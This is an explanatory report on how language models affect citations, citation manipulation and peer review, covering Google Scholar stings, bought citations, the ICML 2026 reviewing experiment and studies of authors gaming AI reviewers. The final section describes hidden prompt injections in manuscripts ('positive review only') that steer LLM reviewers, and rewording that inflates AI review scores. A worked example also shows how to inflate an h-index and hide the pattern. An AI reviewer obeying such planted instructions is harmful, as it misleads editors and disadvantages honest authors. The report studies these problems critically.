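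Experiments can isolate the LLM's own choice of citations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six LLMs write replacements. The LLMs chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones the human authors chose, and the gap was largest in sentences endorsing the cited work. In sentences disagreeing with it, the LLMs' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older.

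This fits the preference for prominent authors better than it fits the broader reading that Kusumegi and colleagues found, although real authors can reject an LLM's suggestions. The evidence on the age of cited work is mixed, since *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which LLMs favoured newer work.

In other respects the LLMs' choices were less biased than people's. Human authors cited themselves or direct collaborators 7% to 10% of the time, compared with at most 1.6% for the LLMs. But the LLMs were less critical, disagreeing with the cited work or contrasting it with the paper's own approach in 11% to 17% of their sentences, compared with 19% of the human ones.

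Different LLMs also tend to choose the same papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models from three companies random sets of 30 real papers, drawn from a pool of 120, and let them cite up to ten from each set. The sets included the real titles and abstracts but false author names and dates, and no citation counts. The 12 papers that each model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with about 16% if it had chosen at random. One model never cited 20 of the papers, although each appeared in about 30 sets. If the model had chosen at random, the chance of it never citing a given paper would have been about one in 190,000.

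Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company, and even the best mixture of models kept more than half of the excess concentration. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, but one of them completed 41 of the 53 tasks, and all the papers were on a single topic.

If the pattern holds more widely, citations will lose some of the independence that makes citation counts informative. If 20 authors each cite a paper because a chatbot suggested it, the paper gains 20 citations that may reflect little more than one judgement.

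## Citations bought or manufactured to raise a count

Some people add references to raise a citation count, either their own or a customer's, a motive that authors who accept a chatbot's suggestions usually lack. These references mostly point to real works, so software that looks for hallucinated references will not catch them.

It is hard to tell carelessness from manipulation in a single paper. Eggleton, who oversees research integrity at the physics publisher IOP, writes in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it* (2026) that the publisher rarely sees direct evidence of a citation deal. Researchers in small fields often cite themselves because few others work on the subject, and a reference that looks irrelevant may describe a method the author used. Everyone the publisher questions blames carelessness.

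### The Google Scholar sting

Scopus counts citations only from sources that an independent board has selected. Google Scholar counts them from almost any document online that looks like a research paper. This helps people find obscure work, but it also lets one person add 50 citations to a paper by uploading 50 documents that cite it, each under a different invented name. Nobody checks whether these authors exist, so the citation count is open to this kind of Sybil attack.

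In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) began by emailing more than 30,000 academics at ten top-ranked universities to find out whether citation counts matter. Most of the 574 who replied said they considered citations when judging candidates for jobs or promotion, and over 60% of that group got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. However, the response rate was low, and academics who care about citations may have been more likely to reply.

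The researchers then collected 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and looked for sudden jumps in citations. Of the authors with such a jump, 114 had been cited at least 18 times by a single paper. The researchers compared five of the most extreme cases with similar authors. On average, 96% of the citations the five received in their best years did not appear in Scopus, compared with 43% for the others. Ten papers each cited the same 45 works by one author.

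To see how easily someone could do this, the researchers invented a scientist at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under the scientist's name. They could not open an account on arXiv, which requires an email address from a credible institution or another user's endorsement. Three other sites, Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate, accepted papers. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which is what 20 papers would produce if each cited the other 19. It also counted citations to papers that the researchers had listed but never written. Authorea deleted its copies after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept the citations.

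The researchers then posed as the scientist and bought 50 citations for $300 from a company they had found during the investigation. The citations arrived within 40 days, in five papers. Four of the papers discussed the politics of fake news but appeared in one special issue of a chemistry journal. All five also cited the same 18 works by another author, so the company had probably combined several customers' orders. Ignoring preprints would not have removed most of the bought citations, because they appeared in a journal.

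The trade has continued since the study appeared in 2024. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found a seller offering 100 citations for $300, half the price per citation that the researchers had paid, though two sellers' prices are weak evidence of a trend. One apparent customer's citations rose from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Many of these came from two fake journals, one of which carried an article about ChatGPT dated 2015. The philosophy index PhilPapers removed both journals within a week of Richardson's post. Google, by contrast, had left another set of bought citations in place for a year after Richardson helped to expose them.

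A citation mill is a business or network that produces documents in order to cite its customers or members. By 2026 paper mills were selling packages of 10, 25 or 50 citations, according to Eggleton, who suggests that AI may be one reason. Authors who can write papers with a chatbot no longer need to pay a mill for them, so mills may be looking for something else to sell.

### Tests with AI-written papers

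The invented scientist's papers cited only the scientist's own work. Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, tested whether an AI-written paper could raise the citation counts of other people's papers. They had ChatGPT write an article on digital forensics that cited at least three papers they already suspected of being fake, and uploaded it to ResearchGate with a statement on the title page that AI had written it. ResearchGate required one author to match a registered user, so they added an invented author with the uploader's surname, which the site accepted.

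The citation counts of the suspect papers rose within 24 hours, but Al-Sinani and Mitchell uploaded only one article and had nothing to compare it with. The suspect papers belonged to a group that cited one another heavily, so other uploads may have caused part of the rise.

In *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics*, Smarsly (2026) reports that another researcher published two papers, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited 50 and 75 of Smarsly's works. Google Scholar indexed each paper within three weeks and added all 125 citations to Smarsly's total, which had been 2,555. Smarsly's h-index stayed at 27, since two papers can add at most two citations to any one work.

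### Raising an h-index from 10 to 20

Someone who wants a higher h-index needs many papers that cite the right works. Suppose a researcher with an h-index of 10 has the citations shown below. To reach 20, the researcher needs at least 20 citations for each of the 20 papers.

| Papers, most cited first | Citations now | Citations missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 60, 41, 32, 26, 22 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | 18, 15, 13, 11, 10 | 33 |
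| 11 to 15 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 65 |
| 16 to 20 | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 84 |

The researcher needs 182 more citations. Each generated paper can cite a given work only once, and the researcher's twentieth paper is 18 citations short, so 18 generated papers are enough if each cites about ten of the researcher's works. At the prices above, buying the 182 citations would cost about $550 to $1,100.

A careful observer could still notice the pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues propose the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. The researcher in the example would score about 10, which is high but not extreme, since 1% of scientists with at least 100 citations score 12 or more. However, the 18 papers would supply about 38% of the researcher's citations. Among Nobel laureates and other highly cited scientists, the share from such bulk citations never exceeded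 20%.

The researcher could hide the pattern by generating 91 papers that each cite only two of the works. The h-index would still reach 20, but the c²-index might be as low as 2. Before LLMs, the researcher would have had to write or copy 73 more papers to hide it this way.

### Ten preprints in two days

In December 2025, Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* described a simpler method. An electrical engineer in China had uploaded ten short documents in two days to TechRxiv, a preprint site run by the engineering association IEEE. Five of them had 37 references each, all to his own papers, and nearly two-thirds of the references in the other five were to his work. His citations had risen from about 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024.

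The engineer had an h-index of 19 in September 2025. It would have been 13 without self-citations, and 9 after also excluding sources with little or no peer review. The 9 may be too low, because it also leaves out conference papers, which are important in computer science and related fields. His h-index on Scopus was 14.

The engineer's Google Scholar profile disappeared on the day Retraction Watch first contacted him, and he did not reply. The documents were still on TechRxiv a year after another researcher complained about them, and IEEE said it was investigating. Nothing in Retraction Watch's report suggests that AI wrote the documents. The engineer used his own name, which made the self-citations easy to find.

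### A network of invented authors

Invented authors make such citations much harder to trace. Around the start of 2026, Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked Google Scholar to see who had cited her. One of the citing papers was a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The copy's six listed authors did not exist, though three of them supposedly worked at the same universities as the real authors. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes what O'Brien and her coauthors found next.

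Many of the copy's references were unrelated to its subject. They most often cited a researcher at a university in China, so Liebel looked up one of that researcher's most cited works, a conference paper from 2025. It had 91 citations, but only four came from papers published by the two main computing associations. The rest came from preprint sites. Liebel opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited it and found no mention of it.

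On SSRN, which the publisher Elsevier owns, Liebel found 15 fake papers that did cite the conference paper. He traced them to the real papers they had copied by searching for technical terms that an LLM would be unlikely to change. The fake papers listed invented authors at real universities, and most of the first authors had an Outlook email address or a fake university one.

The researcher in China denied any part in it. He said he had noticed unusual citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked SSRN and Authorea to retract the papers. He suspected that someone whose name is spelled the same had impersonated him, and he asked Retraction Watch to present him as the whistleblower. He also said fake citations harmed his reputation and did not benefit him.

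The first fake paper also frequently cited a postgraduate student in Sydney. The student told Baltes that he had nothing to do with the paper, suggested asking SSRN whose account had submitted it, and wrote to SSRN to have it removed. SSRN had removed 11 of the 15 papers for plagiarism before Retraction Watch asked about them, and it removed the other four afterwards.

It is unclear who uploaded the papers. A citation mill may have uploaded them for a customer, and could have cited other people as well to hide who was paying. Liebel and Baltes point out that someone could also add fake citations to a colleague's record to make the colleague look dishonest. The citations would look the same in each case, so they alone cannot show which happened.

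### An old fraud with a new disguise

People were inflating citation counts long before ChatGPT. In 2010 a hoax made a fictitious scientist called Ike Antkare one of the most cited in the world. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) describes citations that appeared in the data sent to databases but not in the papers themselves. Adding them requires no new text. Where nobody checks what a document contains, AI only reduces the time it takes to write a fake one.

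AI makes more difference where somebody does check. An LLM can disguise copied text from plagiarism checkers, as happened with the NHANES papers, and can invent as many authors as a citation mill needs. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found 1,655 papers on the free archive Zenodo attributed to two nonexistent journals. Nearly all had been registered in March and April 2026 but were dated from 2020 to 2023.

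Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, appearing on 77 of these papers. Some versions of the chatbot Claude often choose this name for fictional experts. When asked to describe such an expert, a 2025 version used the name 66% of the time, but a later version only 6%. Investigators can search for such names for now, but a citation mill can avoid them by supplying its own names.

A committee with 200 applicants can't read everything, and it may use citations to decide whose papers to read. Inflated counts can therefore keep an honest applicant off the shortlist, even if the committee reads the shortlisted work carefully. Some academics argue that inflated counts do little harm because careful evaluators read the work. That is a good reason not to hire or promote anyone on the basis of a count, but it doesn't help applicants whose work goes unread. Smarsly cites research by Lim and colleagues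 in which about 92% of the promotion policies examined mentioned citation-based measures, though this doesn't show how much weight committees give them.

No study has yet measured what share of citations is bought or manufactured, or how much AI has added. The best evidence covers particular groups. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, examined 2,988 papers from five accounts they suspected of selling citations. They found 240 sets of papers with identical reference lists, and one author had received 224 of 436 citations from papers in such sets. They could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some of the lists may have differed in the references they missed.

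A larger study covered 33,159 papers in cancer journals and flagged about 4,000 that resembled the products of paper mills. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than others in their first few years but had fewer readers. 许's *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (2026) reports that the papers dated from 2012 to 2023, so most were written before ChatGPT existed. The software that flagged them can mistake genuine papers for fakes. To estimate AI's share, researchers would need to randomly sample citations from before and after LLMs spread, and trace who wrote the citing papers and why they cited each work.

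## Peer reviews written with language models

Peer review is easier to study than citations. ICLR keeps the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers public, so anyone can check them for signs of AI writing. In 2026 ICML ran a randomised experiment on its reviewers' use of LLMs.

### How many reviews involve an LLM

In 2024 Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several major computer science conferences (cited in Kim and colleagues' paper on the ICML experiment). They based the estimate on word frequencies, the kind of evidence Kusumegi and colleagues later used for preprints. This method can estimate how much of a large body of text LLMs wrote, but it can't identify which reviews contain that text.

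A detector instead classifies each review separately. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 reviews of equal length, and an LLM wrote 10% of the text. A perfect detector of fully AI-written reviews would flag 10% of the reviews if the LLM wrote 100 of them in full, but none if it wrote a tenth of each one.

The best-known count of AI-generated peer reviews comes from Pangram, which sells AI detection software. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company's detector classed 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* puts the total number of reviews at 75,800. More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement.

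Pangram benefits when AI writing seems common and its detector seems accurate. But when Pangram tested the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it flagged none as fully AI-generated, so it is unlikely that many of the 15,899 reviews were purely human work. It is less clear how many reviewers formed their own opinion and had an LLM rewrite it. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed human reviews as LLM-written when an LLM had only polished them.

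Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the word-frequency method to individual reviews and counted those with an estimated LLM share above 15%. These figures all measure different things, so they do not form a trend:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Share of review text at several conferences | 6.5% to 16.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | ICLR 2025 reviews with more than 15% LLM text | 26.65% |
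| Emi | ICLR 2026 reviews that are fully AI-generated | 21% |
| Kim and colleagues | ICML 2026 reviewers who reported using an LLM | 50.5% |

### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. In 2026 it received 24,661 papers and introduced two policies. One kept the ban, and the other let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors insisted on the ban for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred limited use, and half were willing to follow either policy.

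Kim and colleagues worked with the organisers to randomise papers and reviewers. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved a random 10% to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review those papers, while reviewers under either policy could review the remaining papers.

| | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
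| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length, about 7%, was too large to put down to chance.

The researchers also randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to limited use. All of them were willing to follow either policy, and their papers all allowed LLM use. For 940 papers, at least one reviewer came from each group, so the groups could be compared on the same papers. The groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points, and the data were compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.07 points in either direction. Reviews under limited use were about 200 characters, or 5.5%, longer.

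Area chairs rated the reviews of papers in the limited-use group slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but the comparison of reviewers on the same papers found no such difference. About half of the 0.08-point difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for review length. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that padding reviews with useless text raised their ratings. Length used to be a rough sign of a reviewer's effort, but reviewers can now use an LLM to write longer reviews with almost no effort.

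### Why the experiment cannot settle the effect of LLMs

Reviewers under both policies used LLMs, so the experiment compared the two policies rather than reviews written with and without LLMs. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM. Under limited use, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited. For example, 24.2% had asked an LLM to suggest feedback or questions, and 16.2% had asked one to draft an outline or part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they had been unsure of the limits.

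The true rates are probably higher. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and the survey left out those the organisers had already caught, many of whom had their own papers desk-rejected by ICML. Reviewers were randomly assigned to either the ban or limited use. In a sample of reviews, Pangram's detector classed 48% of those from the ban group as human-written, compared with 35% from the limited-use group. The ban allowed spelling and grammar checkers, which may account for some of the other 52%.

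Because LLM use overlapped between the two policies, the result on scores is less informative than it looks. According to Pangram's figures, the policy changed whether a review contained AI text in only about 13% of cases. The data allow the limited-use policy to have raised the average score by at most 0.07 points. If those 13% of reviews accounted for all of that increase, using an LLM raised each of their scores by more than half a point. The survey implies a much tighter limit of about 0.1 points by the same reasoning, because reported use rose from 22.5% under the ban to 91.5% under limited use.

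Average scores and acceptance rates also cannot show whether reviewers became better or worse at telling good papers from bad ones. If LLMs had led ICML to accept 500 weak papers in place of 500 strong ones, the acceptance rate would have been the same.

The results give weak evidence on whether LLMs made reviewers' errors more correlated. If they had, papers' average scores would have been more spread out, but the standard deviation was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under limited use. However, LLMs may also pull scores towards the middle, which would hide the effect.

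### Leniency towards weak papers

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Having an LLM reword a review shouldn't change its score, so Emi concluded that many reviewers had let the LLM judge the paper. But reviewers who use LLMs might be more generous anyway, or might review different papers. Comparing reviews of the same paper can rule out the second explanation. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a study that did this, in which AI-assisted reviews of ICLR papers gave scores about 0.14 points higher and raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

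Sharma and colleagues investigated whether LLMs also favour papers that other LLMs helped to write. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, LLM-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, on a scale of 1 to 10, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Most of this apparent favouritism disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. The gaps were then 0.24 and 0.34 points, and the difference between them could have been due to chance.

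The researchers then grouped papers by quality, using the score from one randomly chosen human review of each paper and leaving that review out of the comparison. LLM-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but scored good papers about the same. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-quality group and 2.2% of the highest.

These two facts are enough to create the appearance of favouritism. Suppose LLM-assisted reviews add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to a strong one. If 80% of LLM-assisted papers and 40% of human-written ones are weak, LLM-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and human-written ones gain 0.2, even though the reviewers ignore whether an LLM helped write the paper. The data do not rule out a little real favouritism, because one of the two analyses still found some for papers of middling quality,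 and each quality group contained few LLM-assisted papers.

Leniency towards weak papers brings their scores closer to those of strong ones, which makes each score less informative. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers without human help, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. Reviewers who used LLMs still distinguished good papers from bad ones, so they had not simply copied scores like these.

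AI-generated reviews may hurt papers as well as help them. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* mentions a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classed as fully AI-generated. It also notes that earlier analyses found AI reviews harsher than human ones.

Area chairs use LLMs too. About 49% of the summaries they wrote for ICLR 2025 had an estimated LLM share above 15%. Given the same review scores, papers with such a summary were somewhat more likely to be accepted, with a chance of about 55% for a paper that would otherwise have had 50%. The LLM was probably not making these decisions, because when Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o decide alone, it accepted 19% of a sample of papers, while the area chairs had accepted 47% of the same sample.

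### How newer models' scores compare with human ones

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones tell papers apart better. For *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 for poster sessions and chosen 100 for talks, its highest category. The researchers matched the three groups by topic, removed the decisions from the papers and turned off web search.

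| Median score (0 to 10) | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none gave talks significantly higher scores than posters. Human reviewers did, but they had an advantage because the conference used their scores to choose the talks. Cortes and Lawrence found that human scores for accepted papers had almost no relation to later citations, so the human distinction between good and excellent papers may not mean much either.

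A second comparison, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), shows that the usefulness of AI review scores depends heavily on the model. For 50 ICLR papers, human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both gave 7.9. GPT-5's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, so an editor could learn something from them after allowing for the inflation. The other two models' scores had no significant correlation with human scores. An area chair usually does not know which model produced an AI-written review.

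Reviews submitted to conferences show a similar gap. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one fully AI-generated review and at least one other review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Part of this gap may be because most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews to average. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that looked AI-generated.

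### The errors LLMs find and the ones they make

LLMs can help reviewers without judging papers. In a randomised experiment covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues had an LLM give reviewers feedback on their reviews. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer, and people who did not know which reviews had changed rated them as more informative. The added length may have raised the ratings, as it did in the NeurIPS experiment. This kind of help threatens independence less, because reviewers form their own opinions before the LLM comments.

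LLMs can also find mistakes that people miss. Kim and colleagues describe a test in which organisers of a machine learning conference inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews caught it. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find some flaws of this kind.

A different team, also led by a researcher named Kim, ran the study of *Nature* papers in which GPT-5.2 outscored the best human reviewers overall. But GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear more often than those reviewers' criticisms. The experts judged 86% of them correct, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79% for the worst. GPT-5.2 scored higher overall because more of its correct criticisms were important and well supported.

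The model also did work that human reviewers tend to skip. When reviewing a physics paper, it read the authors' code and found that the text, the algorithm and the code did not clearly describe the same method. The expert who judged this criticism admitted that they rarely read code because it takes too long.

Its most common weakness was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. It criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, routinely keep within their collaboration. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to the correction.

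Someone who knows the field can dismiss such complaints quickly, but an area chair from a neighbouring field may have to reread the paper. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas, who argues that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. That overstates the effort for criticisms that point to a particular line of code, but it is more plausible for claims that something is missing, which a reader can check only by searching the whole paper.

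AAAI, another large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers submitted for 2026 an AI review, labelled as such, alongside the human ones. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to make technical errors and exaggerate minor problems. Emi points out that authors can ask an LLM for criticism before they submit, so an AI review may tell them little new.

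### Whether several AI reviews are several opinions

Three reviews may amount to fewer than three independent opinions if similar LLMs wrote them, though an area chair would normally treat them as three. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same 60 papers. The correlation between an LLM's score and a human's was 0.15 for those papers, and the correlation between two human reviewers' scores was 0.18 across the whole conference.

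These are correlations between scores, and two reviewers who both judged every paper perfectly would also agree. The effective number depends on the correlation between errors, which nobody has measured for reviews because nobody knows a paper's true quality. The figures do allow a rough estimate. If the two LLMs agreed because they both recognised good papers, their scores should have been closer to human scores too. Suppose that quality is the only thing human reviewers' scores have in common. The part of the LLMs' correlation that comes from quality is then

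0.15² / 0.18 = 0.125

and the correlation between their errors is

(0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.42

At that correlation, three AI reviews count as about 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number count as only 2.4. The estimated correlation is close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured for LLMs on a task with known answers. But 60 papers is a small sample, and the LLMs may have agreed about real strengths and flaws that human reviewers overlooked. This calculation counts such agreement as error.

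Panels that mix human and AI reviewers seem to produce less duplicate criticism than all-AI panels. In the study of *Nature* papers, a human and an AI reviewer made the same criticism in about 5% of possible pairings, only slightly more often than two humans did and far less often than two AI reviewers did.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) looked for the same effect in reviews that conferences and journals had received. An LLM listed the problems each review raised and matched those that appeared in more than one review of the same paper. Gusev measured overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises eight problems, another raises five, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

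At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Each review raised slightly more problems, but three reviews together covered fewer different ones (19.0, down from 19.9). A third review added 5.46 new problems, down about 11% from 6.12, so an extra review is still well worth having.

LLMs probably explain part of the increase. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-written or LLM-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Shared writing style could account for only a little of this gap, because overlap rose by less than one point when an LLM rewrote older human reviews. The gap also doesn't seem to come from reviewers whose own style the detector mistakes for an LLM's, since reviews from before ChatGPT showed no similar gap.

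But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have asked a chatbot what was wrong with a paper and written up the answer in their own words, which a detector would miss. The papers may also have changed. If more authors make the same obvious mistakes, more reviewers will notice them without a chatbot's help.

Conferences that want several AI reviews could try to vary them. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system that searches the literature and questions the submission along a slightly different path each time. Its reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human panels and 0.01 to 0.02 for models specially trained to write reviews. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), LLMs instructed to be permissive or critical often disagreed. This disagreement adds little information, because the instructions determine in advance which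 reviewers will be harsh. A system that reads different sources each time is more likely to find something new.

AI reviewers may become more alike if developers train them on today's reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that models trained on AI-written reviews gave scores that were closer together and wrote less varied reviews. The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models, and a system trained on carefully selected conference reviews kept more variety.

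## Papers written to sway an automated reviewer

Authors can use the same chatbots that reviewers use. An author can test a paper on a few colleagues, but they take days to reply, can read it for the first time only once, and may have different tastes from the reviewers. An LLM can review 20 drafts in a few minutes, each with no memory of the others. If a reviewer then uses the same model, or one that gives similar reviews, the author already knows roughly what the review will contain.

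### Hidden instructions

Some authors have put hidden instructions in their papers that tell an LLM reviewer what to write. *'Positive review only'* (Nikkei Asia, July 2025) reported such instructions in 17 arXiv preprints, whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. The text was white or extremely small, so a person would miss it but an LLM would read it. Ten days later *Nature* reported 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine. The two counts probably overlap.

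*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorted 18 manuscripts by their hidden prompts. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, including which strengths to praise.

A KAIST professor told Nikkei Asia that the instruction in a paper due to appear at ICML was inappropriate and that the authors would withdraw it. A Waseda professor defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". But an author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could have asked for a harmless telltale phrase, as the organisers of NeurIPS 2026 did in their hidden text, according to The Transmitter. The instructions in the papers asked for praise, so an author would benefit whenever a lazy reviewer went unnoticed.

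Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) showed that hidden instructions had also reached journals by November 2026. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found one in a preprint, written inside a figure in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. Retraction Watch also describes one in a paper published in a biomedical engineering journal. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

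*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled studies in which such instructions led AI reviewers to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses. But the instructions are risky, because anyone who finds the text can prove what the author did, and most conferences then reject the paper.

### Papers that LLMs write and LLMs review

Authors could also benefit without hiding anything, if LLM reviewers prefer papers that LLMs wrote. In *LLM-REval*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulation, which they later updated with 2026 models. They took 100 papers people had submitted to ICLR and had a program built on two DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. The program searched the literature, chose an idea and designed experiments, but predicted the results instead of running the experiments. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers capped each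 predicted improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper.

GPT-5.5 gave the LLM-written papers an average score of 5.77 out of 10 and the human-written ones 5.44. It preferred the LLM-written paper in 47% of pairs and the human-written one in 19%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored the LLM-written papers higher, by 0.17 and 0.14 points respectively.

The researchers then had two annotators judge each of the 15 pairs in which the LLM-written paper had the largest lead. The annotators, who did not know who had written which paper, chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the LLM-written one in 10, with three ties. If annotators had no preference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. These 15 pairs were also the ones where an LLM reviewer was most likely to have made a mistake. The check therefore suggests that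 people did not share the LLM's strongest preferences, but not that they would prefer the human papers across all 100 pairs.

LLM reviewers also scored papers about the risks and failures of AI 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even though human reviewers had scored the two groups equally.

### Rewording without changing the science

Comparing two versions of the same paper is a cleaner test, because the research should stay the same. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a test in which an LLM rewrote each of 60 ICLR papers after seeing an AI review of it, for about 25 cents a paper. A single rewrite raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. However, some rewrites changed the science by adding interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support.

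Testing many versions works better. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. In each of five rounds, an LLM usually wrote four new versions of the best abstract so far and reviewed the paper six times with each. This took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. They tried three approaches on 80 rejected conference papers: keeping the exact meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating.

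At least one approach produced a statistically significant gain for about 38% of papers. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT-5.4 Mini. However, each paper had three chances to pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate, so up to about 14% could have passed even if wording made no difference. When a different model reviewed the papers, fewer gained, but the gains were about as large. The method was also less reliable for 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*, producing significant gains for four with Gemini and one with GPT.

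In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let an LLM revise papers, including the introduction, discussion and account of earlier research, without changing the figures, equations or results. After up to eight rounds of revision, the automated reviewer's scores for more than 500 papers had risen by an average of 1.21 points. One paper's score rose from 3 to 6 with no new experiments. The original review had listed its use of only two datasets as a weakness. The revised paper described them as "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated that phrase as a strength.

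The higher scores do not seem to come only from clearer writing, which would be a fair reason for them. Yang and colleagues found that changing how a paper presented its place in earlier research helped more than polishing sentences and reformatting tables. In the abstract study, scores for soundness rose more than scores for presentation, although the experiments were the same. Some revisions do improve papers. For *LLM-REval*, annotators checked 174 criticisms that authors could address by changing the text, and found that LLM-guided revisions had addressed 81.

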